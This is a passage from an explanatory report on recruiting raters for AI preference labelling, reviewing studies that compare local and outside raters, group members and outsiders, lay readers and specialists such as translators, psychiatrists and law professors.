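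Developers could ask local raters to give a short reason for each choice, then add any missing fact behind that reason to the prompt or one of the answers. Suppose residents prefer the longer route to the station because the underpass floods. If neither answer mentions flooding, the reward model may learn to favour longer routes. Even if one answer mentions it, the model won't learn which underpasses flood in the next town.

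### A national sample in place of a local one

If residents are hard to recruit, a developer might use a broad national pool or an AI model instead. Bollen, Higton Durrant and Sands (2025), in *Nationally representative, locally misaligned*, tested AI models as substitutes for residents using 85 street photographs from Detroit. A representative sample of 2,430 Detroit residents rated one photograph each, and 800 people from a nationally representative sample rated three each, giving about 28 ratings per photograph from each sample. Five generative models also rated every photograph 30 times for wealth, safety by day and by night, and disorder.

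GPT-4o, the best performer, matched the national sample well on wealth, safety and disorder. Its average ratings of wealth had a correlation of 0.83 with the national sample's and 0.73 with the residents'. For safety and disorder, its correlations with the national sample were between 0.80 and 0.83, but with the residents they were about 0.6 for safety and only 0.16 for disorder. Correlation doesn't change if one group rates every street higher by the same amount, so these figures reflect how the streets compare with one another, which is what matters when raters choose between two of them. Greater disagreement among the residents may have lowered the correlations with their ratings, just as greater disagreement among the Mexican students made their ratings harder to predict.

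Telling GPT-4o "you live in Detroit" did not help. Its correlation with residents on disorder was 0.15 with the instruction and 0.16 without it. The instruction seems to have lowered the model's safety ratings generally without improving how it ranked the photographs. GPT-4o rated night-time safety significantly higher than residents did on 16% of photographs, down from 52%, but it rated daytime safety significantly lower than they did on 38%, up from 11%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Bollen and colleagues doubt that the problem will go away by itself, because survey data from hard-to-reach populations are scarce.

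Matching a national pool to the city's racial make-up would not solve the problem either. About three-quarters of Detroit's residents identify as Black, but on these questions Black Detroiters' ratings were closer to those of other Detroiters than to those of Black people in the national sample.

### When the question concerns a community

Knowing a community can matter as much as knowing its streets. Patton and colleagues found that community members and graduate students disagreed over gang-related language when labelling social media posts from Chicago. The students could learn the labelling rules from a manual, but they could not easily learn from it what a phrase means to the people who use it.

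In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) examined whether outsiders misjudge remarks about a group in a consistent direction. They recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups. A language model had written the posts for an earlier dataset, and many appeared inside an invented conversation. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group from 1 to 5, with scores above 3 counted as toxic.

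Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, but chance could produce much of that, as it could with the pairs of raters in MultiPref. If all six raters came from a single pool and each gave the more common verdict 75% of the time, two panels of three would reach different majority verdicts on about 26% of posts.

The direction of the differences is better evidence. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the disagreements were more evenly balanced. A developer therefore cannot correct outsiders' labels by adding or subtracting the same amount for every group, because a correction that improves the labels for one group would make them worse for another.

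Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same small language model on three versions of the labels and tested it on 669 posts. Accuracy was 75.2% with members' labels, 72.3% with outsiders' labels and 74.9% with a majority vote of both. The difference between members' labels and the combined vote amounts to two posts. The test also favoured members' labels because it used the members' own verdicts as the correct answers. That is reasonable if members are the authority on what is toxic to them, but a developer has to decide whether they are before running such a test, and the result cannot justify that decision.

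### How the gap depends on the question

The gap between two pools of raters can vary from one question to another, even when the raters and places are the same. In the Geo-Wiki project, volunteers label satellite images of squares of land about a kilometre across. *Comparing the Quality of Crowdsourced Data Contributed by Expert and Non-Experts* (See, Comber and colleagues, 2013) compared 29 volunteers who had a background in remote sensing or spatial science with 33 who had little or none. Most volunteers had presumably never visited the places they labelled, so the study compares specialists with lay raters rather than locals with outsiders. Three experts agreed on the reference labels for 299 control points.

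The specialists were better at naming the type of land cover, such as forest, shrub or crops. The volunteers received the control points in three sets. The last set contained only farmland, or farmland mixed with natural vegetation, and had sharper images.

| Control points | Specialists correct | Non-specialists correct |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 69.2% | 62.4% |
| Second set | 72.3% | 61.9% |
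| Third set (farmland, sharper images) | 84.6% | 65.9% |

The specialists gained far more from the easier final set. Sharper images may help most when a rater already knows what to look for.

The volunteers also estimated human impact, meaning visible evidence of human activity, from 0% for untouched land to 100% for a city centre. Specialists and non-specialists differed little. On the regression line, a score of 50% from a specialist corresponds to an average control score of about 44%, compared with about 48% for a non-specialist. Another regression in the same paper reverses the direction of this difference, so it is safest to treat it as small and uncertain.

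See and colleagues also conclude that volunteers underestimated human impact by roughly 30%, but this does not follow from their regression. They predicted the control score from the volunteer's score and obtained:

control score = 11.3 + 0.699 × volunteer's score

According to the formula, volunteers' scores were too high above about 38% and too low below it. If a volunteer gives 80%, the formula predicts a control score of about 67%, and if a volunteer gives 20%, it predicts about 25%. The slope of 0.699 therefore doesn't mean that volunteers' scores were about 30% too low, as See and colleagues concluded. Random errors alone can produce a slope below 1, because unusually high scores tend to include upward errors and unusually low scores tend to include downward errors. See and colleagues also observed a general tendency to underestimate when they compared the distributions of scores, and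 that tendency may be real. To measure it, they would need to subtract the average control score from the average volunteer score on the same points.

The same project shows why developers should not use consistency as a test of expertise. When volunteers saw a location a second time, specialists gave the same land-cover label 75.7% of the time and non-specialists 76.7%. The non-specialists were less accurate, which suggests that they repeated many of their mistakes.

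Raters from different countries can understand the words in a question differently. Comber, Mooney and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing*, analysed 30,303 Geo-Wiki labels for locations in North and South America. Twenty contributors came from one country, which the researchers disguised as "Gondor", and 119 came from elsewhere. The Gondor group labelled 18.1% of its locations as shrub, compared with 7.7% for everyone else. Specialists labelled 11.8% as shrub and non-specialists 10.7%. The land-cover maps that the researchers built from the labels also differed more by nationality than by expertise.

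Comber and colleagues had no reference labels, so they could not tell who was wrong, or whether anyone was. Countries define a forest differently, for example by the minimum height of the trees or how much ground they must cover, and contributors may have applied their own countries' definitions. But much of the Gondor data came from a single labelling campaign, so something about that campaign could also explain the result. In either case, a developer can reduce the problem with little effort by defining terms such as "shrub" in the instructions, with pictures.

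### Recruiting for local experience

One recent dataset comes closer to preference labelling, because its raters judged answers written by AI models. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice. Some errors were subtle, as in an Indonesian example where a story used the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. AI judges found fewer than half of the errors the raters had marked.

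The researchers behind these datasets used quite different rules to decide who counted as local.

| Dataset | Who counted as a local or a member | Area or community |
|---|---|---|
| Santani and colleagues | Students born in the city or resident for at least eight years | One city |
| Medina Rios and colleagues | Students at a school in Guanajuato | Three cities |
| Bollen and colleagues | A representative sample of current residents | One city |
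| Suvarna and colleagues | US residents who identified with the group | A group across one country |
| *JuICE* | Native speakers who had spent at least half their life in the country | One country |

The *JuICE* rule suits its purpose, because people usually learn what a scent or a phrase suggests while growing up and rarely forget it. It would work less well for practical questions about a town. The time a rater must have lived in the country rises with age, from ten years for a 20-year-old to thirty for a 60-year-old. A 50-year-old who emigrated at 26 also qualifies but may know little about the country's current buses or rents. Someone who has spent a lifetime in Indonesia may never have visited the city that a question is about.

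Developers should therefore start from the knowledge that a question requires and ask prospective raters about that.

| Question | Who is likely to know | What to ask when recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| Does this story ring true for readers in Indonesia? | People who grew up there | How long they lived there, and at what ages |
| Which path to the station stays dry in winter? | People who walk it now | Whether they walked it last winter |
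| Is this street safe late at night? | People who use it at that hour | How often they use it, when, and whether alone |
| Would this remark insult members of a group? | Members of that group | How they identify, plus their age and region |

Little evidence supports any particular minimum period of residence. A rater may learn a bus network in well under eight years but need longer than that to learn a dialect. It is better to record how many years each rater lived in the place, and when they last lived there, than only whether they passed a threshold. The developer can then check whether newcomers and long-standing residents choose differently, and change the rule if they do.

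Seed questions can check whether raters have the experience they claim, which matters when the work is paid and anyone can enter a local postcode. A good seed question has a documented answer that residents learn in daily life, such as which of two footpaths the council closed after last winter's floods. The developer should first try each question on outsiders, with the same web access the raters will have. If the outsiders do as well as the residents, the question does not test local experience.

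A short test will turn away many real residents. Suppose each question has two choices and a typical resident answers 85% correctly. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, about 82% of residents would pass, as would about 5% of people who guess. With twenty questions and a pass mark of 15, about 93% of residents and 2% of guessers would pass.

Seed questions should cover only facts. The developer can't know in advance the right answer to a question like whether a street feels unsafe. If the developer treats the majority view of residents as the correct answer, the test will exclude residents who see the place differently for good reasons.

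### When locals disagree or have something to gain

Residents may disagree because they know different parts of a place or use it in different ways. Medina Rios and colleagues suggest that agreement among their students was low partly because some lived in the suburbs and others in the centre. They also suspect that men and women judge danger differently, since local members of the team reported that women seldom walk alone through alleys without security features. They could not test either explanation, because they had not linked the ratings to details about each student. In Detroit, GPT-4o's ratings were closer to women residents' ratings than to men's, especially on safety, which suggests that men and women there judge the same streets differently.

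Developers should link each label to a few relevant details about the rater, with the rater's consent, and compare groups before averaging their labels. If women and men disagree about whether to walk through an alley at night, advice based on the majority vote will be wrong for one group. The prompt should state who is walking and at what time, and raters in that position should choose between the answers.

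Requiring locals to agree unanimously can also discard real knowledge. *JuICE* had two native speakers read each answer and included an error only if everyone who checked it agreed. This makes the listed errors more trustworthy. But a reader from the region where a story is set might notice a mistake that someone from the capital cannot confirm, and the dataset would leave it out.

Some locals also have an interest in what visitors are told. A restaurant owner might prefer a route that takes tourists past her door, while people on a quiet street might want tourists sent elsewhere. These studies did not measure how such interests affect judgements, and the direction of any effect is hard to guess. Medina Rios and colleagues note that Guanajuato's dependence on tourism makes residents care about its image, yet the local students in both Mexican studies judged the streets more harshly than outsiders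 did.

Developers can ask raters whether they own property or run a business in the area, and give questions that could affect those interests to other raters. They can also ask residents for facts instead of a recommendation, such as whether a street is lit and busy at eleven at night. Visitors, or raters standing in for them, can then decide whether a shorter walk is worth the risk.

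## Where lay raters and specialists choose differently

A rater who believes the valve theory of thermostats, that a higher setting heats a room faster, has a mistaken reason to prefer the wrong answer about heating. On many specialist subjects, however, lay raters have no idea which answer is right but still have to choose. They tend to rely on surface cues that anyone can see without knowing the subject, such as length, fluency, layout and confidence.

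Surface cues such as clarity and fluency are a weaker guide to the accuracy of AI answers than to that of people's writing. A person who explains a subject clearly often understands it, but a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

A small change to the Bradley-Terry formula shows when lay raters and specialists choose differently. Suppose the gap a rater perceives between two answers is the gap in style plus the fraction of the gap in substance that the rater can judge. Let that fraction be 1 for specialists and 0.2 for lay raters, and assume both groups value good style equally. The table uses these invented numbers.

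| The two answers | Specialists choosing B | Lay raters choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| B better on substance by 1, A better on style by 0.4 | 65% | 45% |
| B better on substance by 1 and on style by 0.4 | 80% | 65% |
| Equal on substance, A better on style by 0.4 | 40% | 40% |
| B better on substance by 3, A better on style by 0.4 | 93% | 55% |

Lay raters and specialists prefer different answers only in the first row, where the more stylish answer is somewhat worse. Specialists respond to style too, but their knowledge usually affects their choice more.

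### A confident tone hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook mistakes. They had several AI models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked a smaller set of the texts themselves.

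| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Random carelessness would not produce that pattern. The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they checked only about 50 to 60 answers of each kind, but the gap for authoritative answers is far too large to be due to chance.

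Part of the gap may come from how Hosking and colleagues combined the labels. In the paper's first experiment, they took the majority verdict of four workers on each answer, and they seem to have done the same here. If each worker independently notices an error 20% of the time, a majority vote with ties counted as half records it only about 10% of the time. A developer looking for factual errors should therefore follow up any error that even one rater reports.

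The researchers were not specialists in these subjects either. The workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which suggests a typical pair took less than three minutes. Lay raters with more time might have found many of the errors these workers missed.

Workers let their overall impression of an answer affect their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the prompt.

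Other workers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. Longer answers also scored higher, until they became repetitive.

Asking workers to check for errors before scoring may help. Those who had just looked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. However, they were partly agreeing with their own earlier marks, so the result does not show that their scores were more accurate.

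### Facts, gaps and medical advice

Specialists and crowdworkers also give different reasons for their choices. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare pairs of paragraph-length answers and explain each choice. Some answers were written by people and some by an early language model. The researchers then read 50 of these explanations alongside 50 by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web pages.

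Specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of the 50 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. One specialist rejected an answer because it falsely claimed that blood thinners break up clots. A lay reader would not notice that error from the wording. Specialists also treated completeness as decisive more often, in 12 explanations against 6, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Crowdworkers more often based their decision on whether an answer was concise and specific.

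The comparison is rough because the two pools judged different questions and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them room to mention more factors. The specialists also spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. But both pools named ease of understanding as decisive more often than any other factor, and they did so at the same rate.

Medical advice is a harder test, because a reader may act on it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had already asked doctors on a health website. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers. The researchers then chose 30 of the doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 less accurate ones, and showed each lay participant ten of these at random.

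Participants could not tell who had written an answer, and guessed correctly about half the time. When they did not know the source, they rated the less accurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. The answers in all three groups averaged 40 to 47 words, so length does not explain the similar ratings. Participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand, rating them 4.5 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the doctors' answers.

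In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI answered that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. This answer could mislead a lay rater because its caution sounds sensible, even though it leaves out the likely cause.

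The study does not show a clear split between lay people and specialists. An answer counted as less accurate if three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes", so some of the less accurate answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The doctors had also written informally, with abbreviations and spelling mistakes that may have lowered their answers' ratings. Physicians themselves rated AI answers more highly when they did not know the source. The language model is now several generations old, so its share of inaccurate answers is a poor guide to current systems. Lay readers gave inaccurate answers nearly the same ratings as the doctors' answers, and this pattern may well persist.

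### Translators and crowdworkers

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations of news articles on the same scale, from 0 to 6. They used ten translations in each of two language pairs, most from the best machine translation systems of 2020 and the rest from people. Each sentence received one score from a crowdworker and three from professional translators.

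| Translation | Crowdworkers' average | Professionals' average |
|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | |
| First human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human translation, heavily reworded | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Highest-scoring machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| **Chinese to English** | | |
| First human translation | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Second human translation | 5.03 | 4.29 |
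| Highest-scoring machine | 5.11 | 4.03 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, crowdworkers scored all ten translations almost the same, between 4.83 and 5.11, and ranked one of the human translations seventh.

A separate group of professionals marked individual errors instead of giving a score. They gave the two human translations from Chinese 3.43 and 3.62 penalty points per sentence, and the best machine translation 5.03. The professionals' preference for human work therefore reflects specific errors, not just stylistic taste.

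A surface cue affected how crowdworkers ranked the heavily reworded German translation. Linguists had changed its vocabulary and sentence structure as much as they could while keeping the meaning. Professionals still ranked it above all the machine translations, but crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. A rater can match a literal translation to the original word by word, but has to understand both texts to see that a free one is correct.

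Crowdworkers and professionals largely agreed about the German translations. They ranked 42 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten translations in the same order. For Chinese to English, they agreed on only 27 of 44 pairs, excluding one that the professionals tied. The professionals' average scores ranged from 3.32 to 5.16 for German but only from 3.89 to 4.34 for Chinese to English. Lay raters apparently noticed the larger differences and missed the smaller ones, although the two language pairs also had different crowdworkers.

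Crowdworkers can give higher scores than professionals and still prefer the same items. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes earlier research in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did across 11 languages. As with the ratings of streets in Guanajuato, such a gap affects preference labels only if it is larger for some items than for others. It was larger for the German machine translations than for the reworded human translation.

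### Trained writers and general readers

The clearest case of specialists and lay readers choosing in opposite directions comes from fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Some AI passages came from ordinary chatbots following instructions, and others came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the complete works of the author being imitated.

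| How the AI text was made | Judged on | Trained writers choosing the AI text | General readers choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions only | Match to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Match to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for instructions alone are converted from the paper's odds ratios. If readers choose the AI text with probability p, the published ratio equals (p / (1 − p))², and this formula reproduces the probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for the fine-tuned model. The squaring makes preferences look stronger than they are. The trained writers' ratio of 0.13 for writing quality corresponds to a preference of less than three to one for human text, although it could be read as nearly eight to one.

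The general readers' majority preference was the opposite of the trained writers'. Carelessness alone would not explain this, since random guessing does not reverse a majority. The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce, so their shared preference was weak.

Trained writers tended to reject passages that AI-detection software identified as machine-written, while general readers were much less inclined to. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of the effect. A reader has to have met a phrase many times to find it stale. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs of machine writing. The software identified 97% of the passages a model wrote from instructions alone, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model.

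Both pools preferred the fine-tuned model's text on average, so a developer who only wanted to know which source was better would have reached the same conclusion from either pool. The pools may still have disagreed about many individual passages.

No measurement can establish whether a passage is good, so the results don't show that general readers misjudged the quality of the writing. A publisher may reasonably care more about what ordinary readers enjoy. The trained writers were also judging their peers' work, although nobody judged their own passages. Whether a passage matches an author's style is closer to a factual question, and a reader who barely knows the author has little basis for answering it.

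### When readers like a text that helps them less

Lay readers' ratings of a text may not show how well they understood it, even when it was written for them. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, studied short summaries of medical research for the general public. They took 50 research abstracts, each with a human-written summary, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each using different instructions. They recruited 150 people without medical training to read and rate summaries and answer three multiple-choice questions on each.

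Readers gave the human and GPT-4 summaries similar ratings for simplicity, coherence, accuracy and coverage of the research. The only significant difference in ratings was that one GPT-4 version scored lower for background information. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. The amount they could recall in writing did not differ significantly.

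Standard readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length, would have been misleading. They scored every GPT-4 version as easier to read than the human summaries. Instructing GPT-4 to write simply did not work as intended either, since readers rated those summaries lowest for simplicity.

Among the 459 responses that passed stricter quality checks, readers who rated a summary higher on any of the five qualities also tended to answer more questions correctly. But a reader can rate two summaries equally and still learn less from one. If a label is meant to record what helps people understand, Guo and colleagues' results support testing readers on the content over asking which version they prefer. The questions need to cover what any good summary should contain, because a question about a detail found only in the human version would unfairly favour that version.

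In the study, readers who called themselves experts on a topic did worst on the questions and spent less time on the task, so developers should not rely on raters to declare their own expertise.

### What lay users ask for that specialists leave out

Lay users also notice problems that specialists may not think of. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians and five maths teachers wrote criteria for judging AI answers in their fields. Five AI models and ten people who had received dietary advice or help with maths did the same. Each wrote criteria after reading the question, then revised or added to them after seeing three AI answers.

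The dietitians set standards that the question did not mention, such as limits on added sugar and diets that the chatbot should not recommend. They also wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, for example about a person's dietary history. Lay users wrote no criteria about diet safety. They asked whether the recommended food fitted their budget, whether the answer listed every ingredient, and whether it included tips for keeping to the diet. In maths, lay users wanted a short introduction and the steps to solve the problem.

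Specialists also care about layout and plain wording, but lay users think of them earlier. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about how easy an answer was to follow. Afterwards they wrote 4.2 each on average, compared with 1.8 for the lay users. Lay users also know what it is like to act on the advice. A diet that is nutritionally sound but costs too much or takes an hour to prepare each evening will not help the person who asked.

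The AI models' criteria mostly restated the question or described features of the answers they were given. One required an explanation of the glycaemic index, a measure of how fast food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. The averages are rough because each group had five people, and a written criterion does not show how much it would matter to someone choosing between two answers.

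Unlike many crowdworkers, the lay participants had all used the service. Szymanski and colleagues recommend involving specialists before any answers exist, so that the answers do not shape their standards. At the same stage, a developer could also ask people who have followed the kind of advice being judged about its cost, effort and clarity. If they raise a practical problem, a specialist can check whether a cheaper or easier option is still safe.

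### When to expect a large gap

Before collecting labels, a developer can sample answer pairs and work out what a rater would need to know to see why the worse answer is worse. If the fault is visible in the answer itself, as with a confusing explanation, lay raters and specialists should usually agree. If the fault is a false claim, they should disagree more often, though time and a search engine may help lay raters catch it. Omissions are probably the hardest faults to notice, because nothing on the page prompts a rater to look for what is missing.

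Disagreement between lay raters and specialists also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Lay raters are likely to reject a much worse answer, as they did with the German translations, unless its style hides the fault. When two answers are close, even specialists disagree more with one another. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), specialists compared long research reports by several AI systems, and their agreement rose substantially when the researchers included only systems of clearly different quality. Some of the disagreement between lay raters and specialists on close pairs is therefore noise.

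Most of the evidence on lay raters comes from AI systems of 2020 to 2024, and the gaps between lay and specialist choices may differ in size for current systems. If both answers in a pair are equally fluent and confident, surface cues will favour neither, so lay labels would be closer to random than to a consistent preference for the worse answer. Collecting more labels would then help only if some raters could judge the substance.

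The gap also depends on how closely the specialist's knowledge fits the question. Hwang and colleagues had computer scientists judge reports either on existing questions near their field or on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. When an AI judge disagreed with them about which passages were relevant, the researchers showed them its reasons. Those judging questions near their field switched to the AI's verdict more often, while those judging their own questions more often called the difference subjective. The questions differed between the two conditions and only five people took part, but the result suggests that specialists just outside their own subject may also defer to a plausible explanation.

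By these conditions, the invented question about heating a room from 14°C to 20°C should produce a large gap if the prompt specifies an ordinary on-off boiler and the user wants a thermometer reading of 20°C. The advice to set the thermostat to 28°C is direct and confident, many lay raters already believe it, and only someone who knows how the boiler works can see what is wrong with it. The gap should be small when two correct answers differ only in how clearly they explain the thermostat's buttons.

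## Whether expert labels can serve as the reference

Calling a lay label wrong because a specialist chose differently assumes that the specialist was right. Developers therefore need evidence that expert labels are accurate before using them as the reference.

A measured outcome is the best evidence that an expert's label is correct. If a heating engineer says that setting the thermostat to 28°C will not warm a room to 20°C any faster than setting it to 20°C, anyone with a thermometer and a clock can check. Where nobody can measure the outcome, agreement between experts who judged independently is some evidence, as long as they don't share a mistake. A developer can also test prospective experts with seed questions, whose answers the developer already knows.

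A professional title is weaker evidence of good judgement. It shows that the holder once met a standard, usually on a different task. Experience improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong, and psychiatrists often don't find out. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

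People with the same title also vary a great deal. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen American professors, all but one tenured, who teach contract law from the same casebook each answered ten typical student questions. Their colleagues then read the answers without knowing who had written them, and could flag any that would harm a student's learning. On average, they flagged one professor's answers 1% of the time and another's almost 40% of the time. The professors had aimed to spend no more than three minutes on each answer, so the flags are weak evidence of how good their careful work would be, but they all worked under the same limit.

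The professors who wrote the best answers were not noticeably better at recognising good ones, although sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest link between the two skills. A developer should therefore test experts on judging answers, not on writing them.

### Three psychiatrists and a five-point scale

Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

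ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

An ICC of 1 means all the raters gave each answer the same score. An ICC near 0 means a score depends almost entirely on who gave it, or on chance. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the answer states the limits of an AI system) to 0.295 for active listening. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range only to 0.22–0.56.

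A constant gap between raters lowers the ICC but does not change which of two answers each rater prefers, as with the ratings of streets in Guanajuato. For example, if one psychiatrist scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the ICC is only 0.33. The ICC is also low when the answers are similar in quality, because the variance between answers is then small.

Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement was of this harmless kind. On boundaries, Expert A's average score was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1. A constant gap between raters can by itself make Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, negative. Alpha was negative for boundaries, and Jafari and colleagues concluded that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But the ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, so on average the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together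 a little.

Expert C also gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, so at least 85% of randomly drawn pairs would have tied on that score. If a developer had forced Expert C to choose between tied answers, the labels would have reflected something other than boundaries.

In the interviews, the experts disagreed in a way that better statistics would not remove. Expert C gave a high score for boundaries only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI system, not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for the answer to avoid posing as therapy and to suggest professional help. More generally, Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, Expert B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, and Expert C asked whether it suited the person's culture and stage of life.

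The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicide, where scores deviated by about 0.60 points on average, and least on answers about ADHD, at 0.46. The paper is inconsistent about whether a high harm score is good or bad, so it is unclear which psychiatrist considered the answers most dangerous.

### Sixteen law professors and a forced choice

The law professors at first seem to agree much better. Salinas and colleagues had two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answer the same student questions. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers 2,918 times, choosing the one they would rather give to a student, and could not record a tie. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and every professor did so at least 56% of the time.

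The professors agreed less about individual pairs. When two professors judged the same pair of answers, one written by Gemini and the other by a colleague, they preferred the same answer about 65% of the time on both legal doctrine and hypothetical cases. They agreed 68% of the time on questions about specific cases and statutes, and 77% of the time on questions about policy.

Even these rates partly reflect the general preference for AI answers. Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with professors. If two professors each picked Gemini 75.9% of the time, independently of each other, they would agree on about 63% of pairs (0.759² + 0.241²). Only the agreement on policy questions is far above 63%.

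Salinas and colleagues concluded that the professors shared a professional standard, partly because they agreed more often than a calculated minimum. That comparison is weak evidence because agreement cannot fall below the minimum, even if every judge flips a coin. For example, if four judges split two against two, the calculated minimum is zero, but two of the six pairs still agree.

Professors chose the human answer more often when its writer had done well with the other judges, which is better evidence that they shared a standard. Longer answers also won more often, so part of that standard may have been a preference for length, although differences in style did not fully explain the AI systems' lead.

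### Why the two panels look so different

Much of the contrast between the psychiatrists and the law professors arises because the psychiatrists' ICC of 0.27 and the professors' 65% agreement rate are on different scales. If chance agreement is 50%, the professors' rate is 30% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If chance agreement also includes the general preference for AI answers, it rises to 63%, and the professors' rate is only about 5% of the way. Apart from policy questions, the professors' choices on individual pairs therefore don't show clearly better agreement than the psychiatrists' scores.

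The tasks also differed. The professors shared the purpose of helping a first-year student and taught from the same book. The researchers had chosen the psychiatrists for their different specialities and approaches, then asked them how an AI system should describe its own limits, a matter on which their profession has no settled rule. The professors also compared polished AI answers with hurried human ones, which probably made many choices easy. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

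The professors agreed most on policy questions, which usually have no settled answer, so the lack of a single correct answer does not by itself make experts disagree.

### Agreement without independence

Judges can also agree closely because they share a habit. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared two ways of having a language model analyse a collection of documents about machine learning, hand surgery or defence policy. The model either wrote its analysis in a single step or followed a structured series of prompts, such as one asking it to identify hidden assumptions. AI judges built on three different models all favoured the structured version. When the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only for a preference, judges from two model families chose it 96.2% of the time.

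Four human experts compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single-step analysis because it was more concrete and kept closer to the facts, and they thought many of the "hidden" assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. One preferred the structured version, and one saw no meaningful difference. Because the four experts came from three fields, some of their disagreement may reflect differences between the fields rather than between the people. The AI judges agreed with each other more than the experts did, so a developer who chose a reference by agreement alone would have picked the AI judges.

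The contrast was similar for stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), five AI judges preferred the stories of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 58.0% of the time. Three of the AI judges used the same underlying model, so their agreement with one another adds little evidence.

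### Scoring keys from experts and from novices

Psychologists have faced the same problem with situational judgement tests. These tests describe a situation, such as a conflict between two team members, and ask which response is best or how good each one is. There is usually no objectively correct answer, so the test's designers often base the scoring key on the average rating that a panel of experts gives each response, and award more marks to people whose ratings are closer to it.

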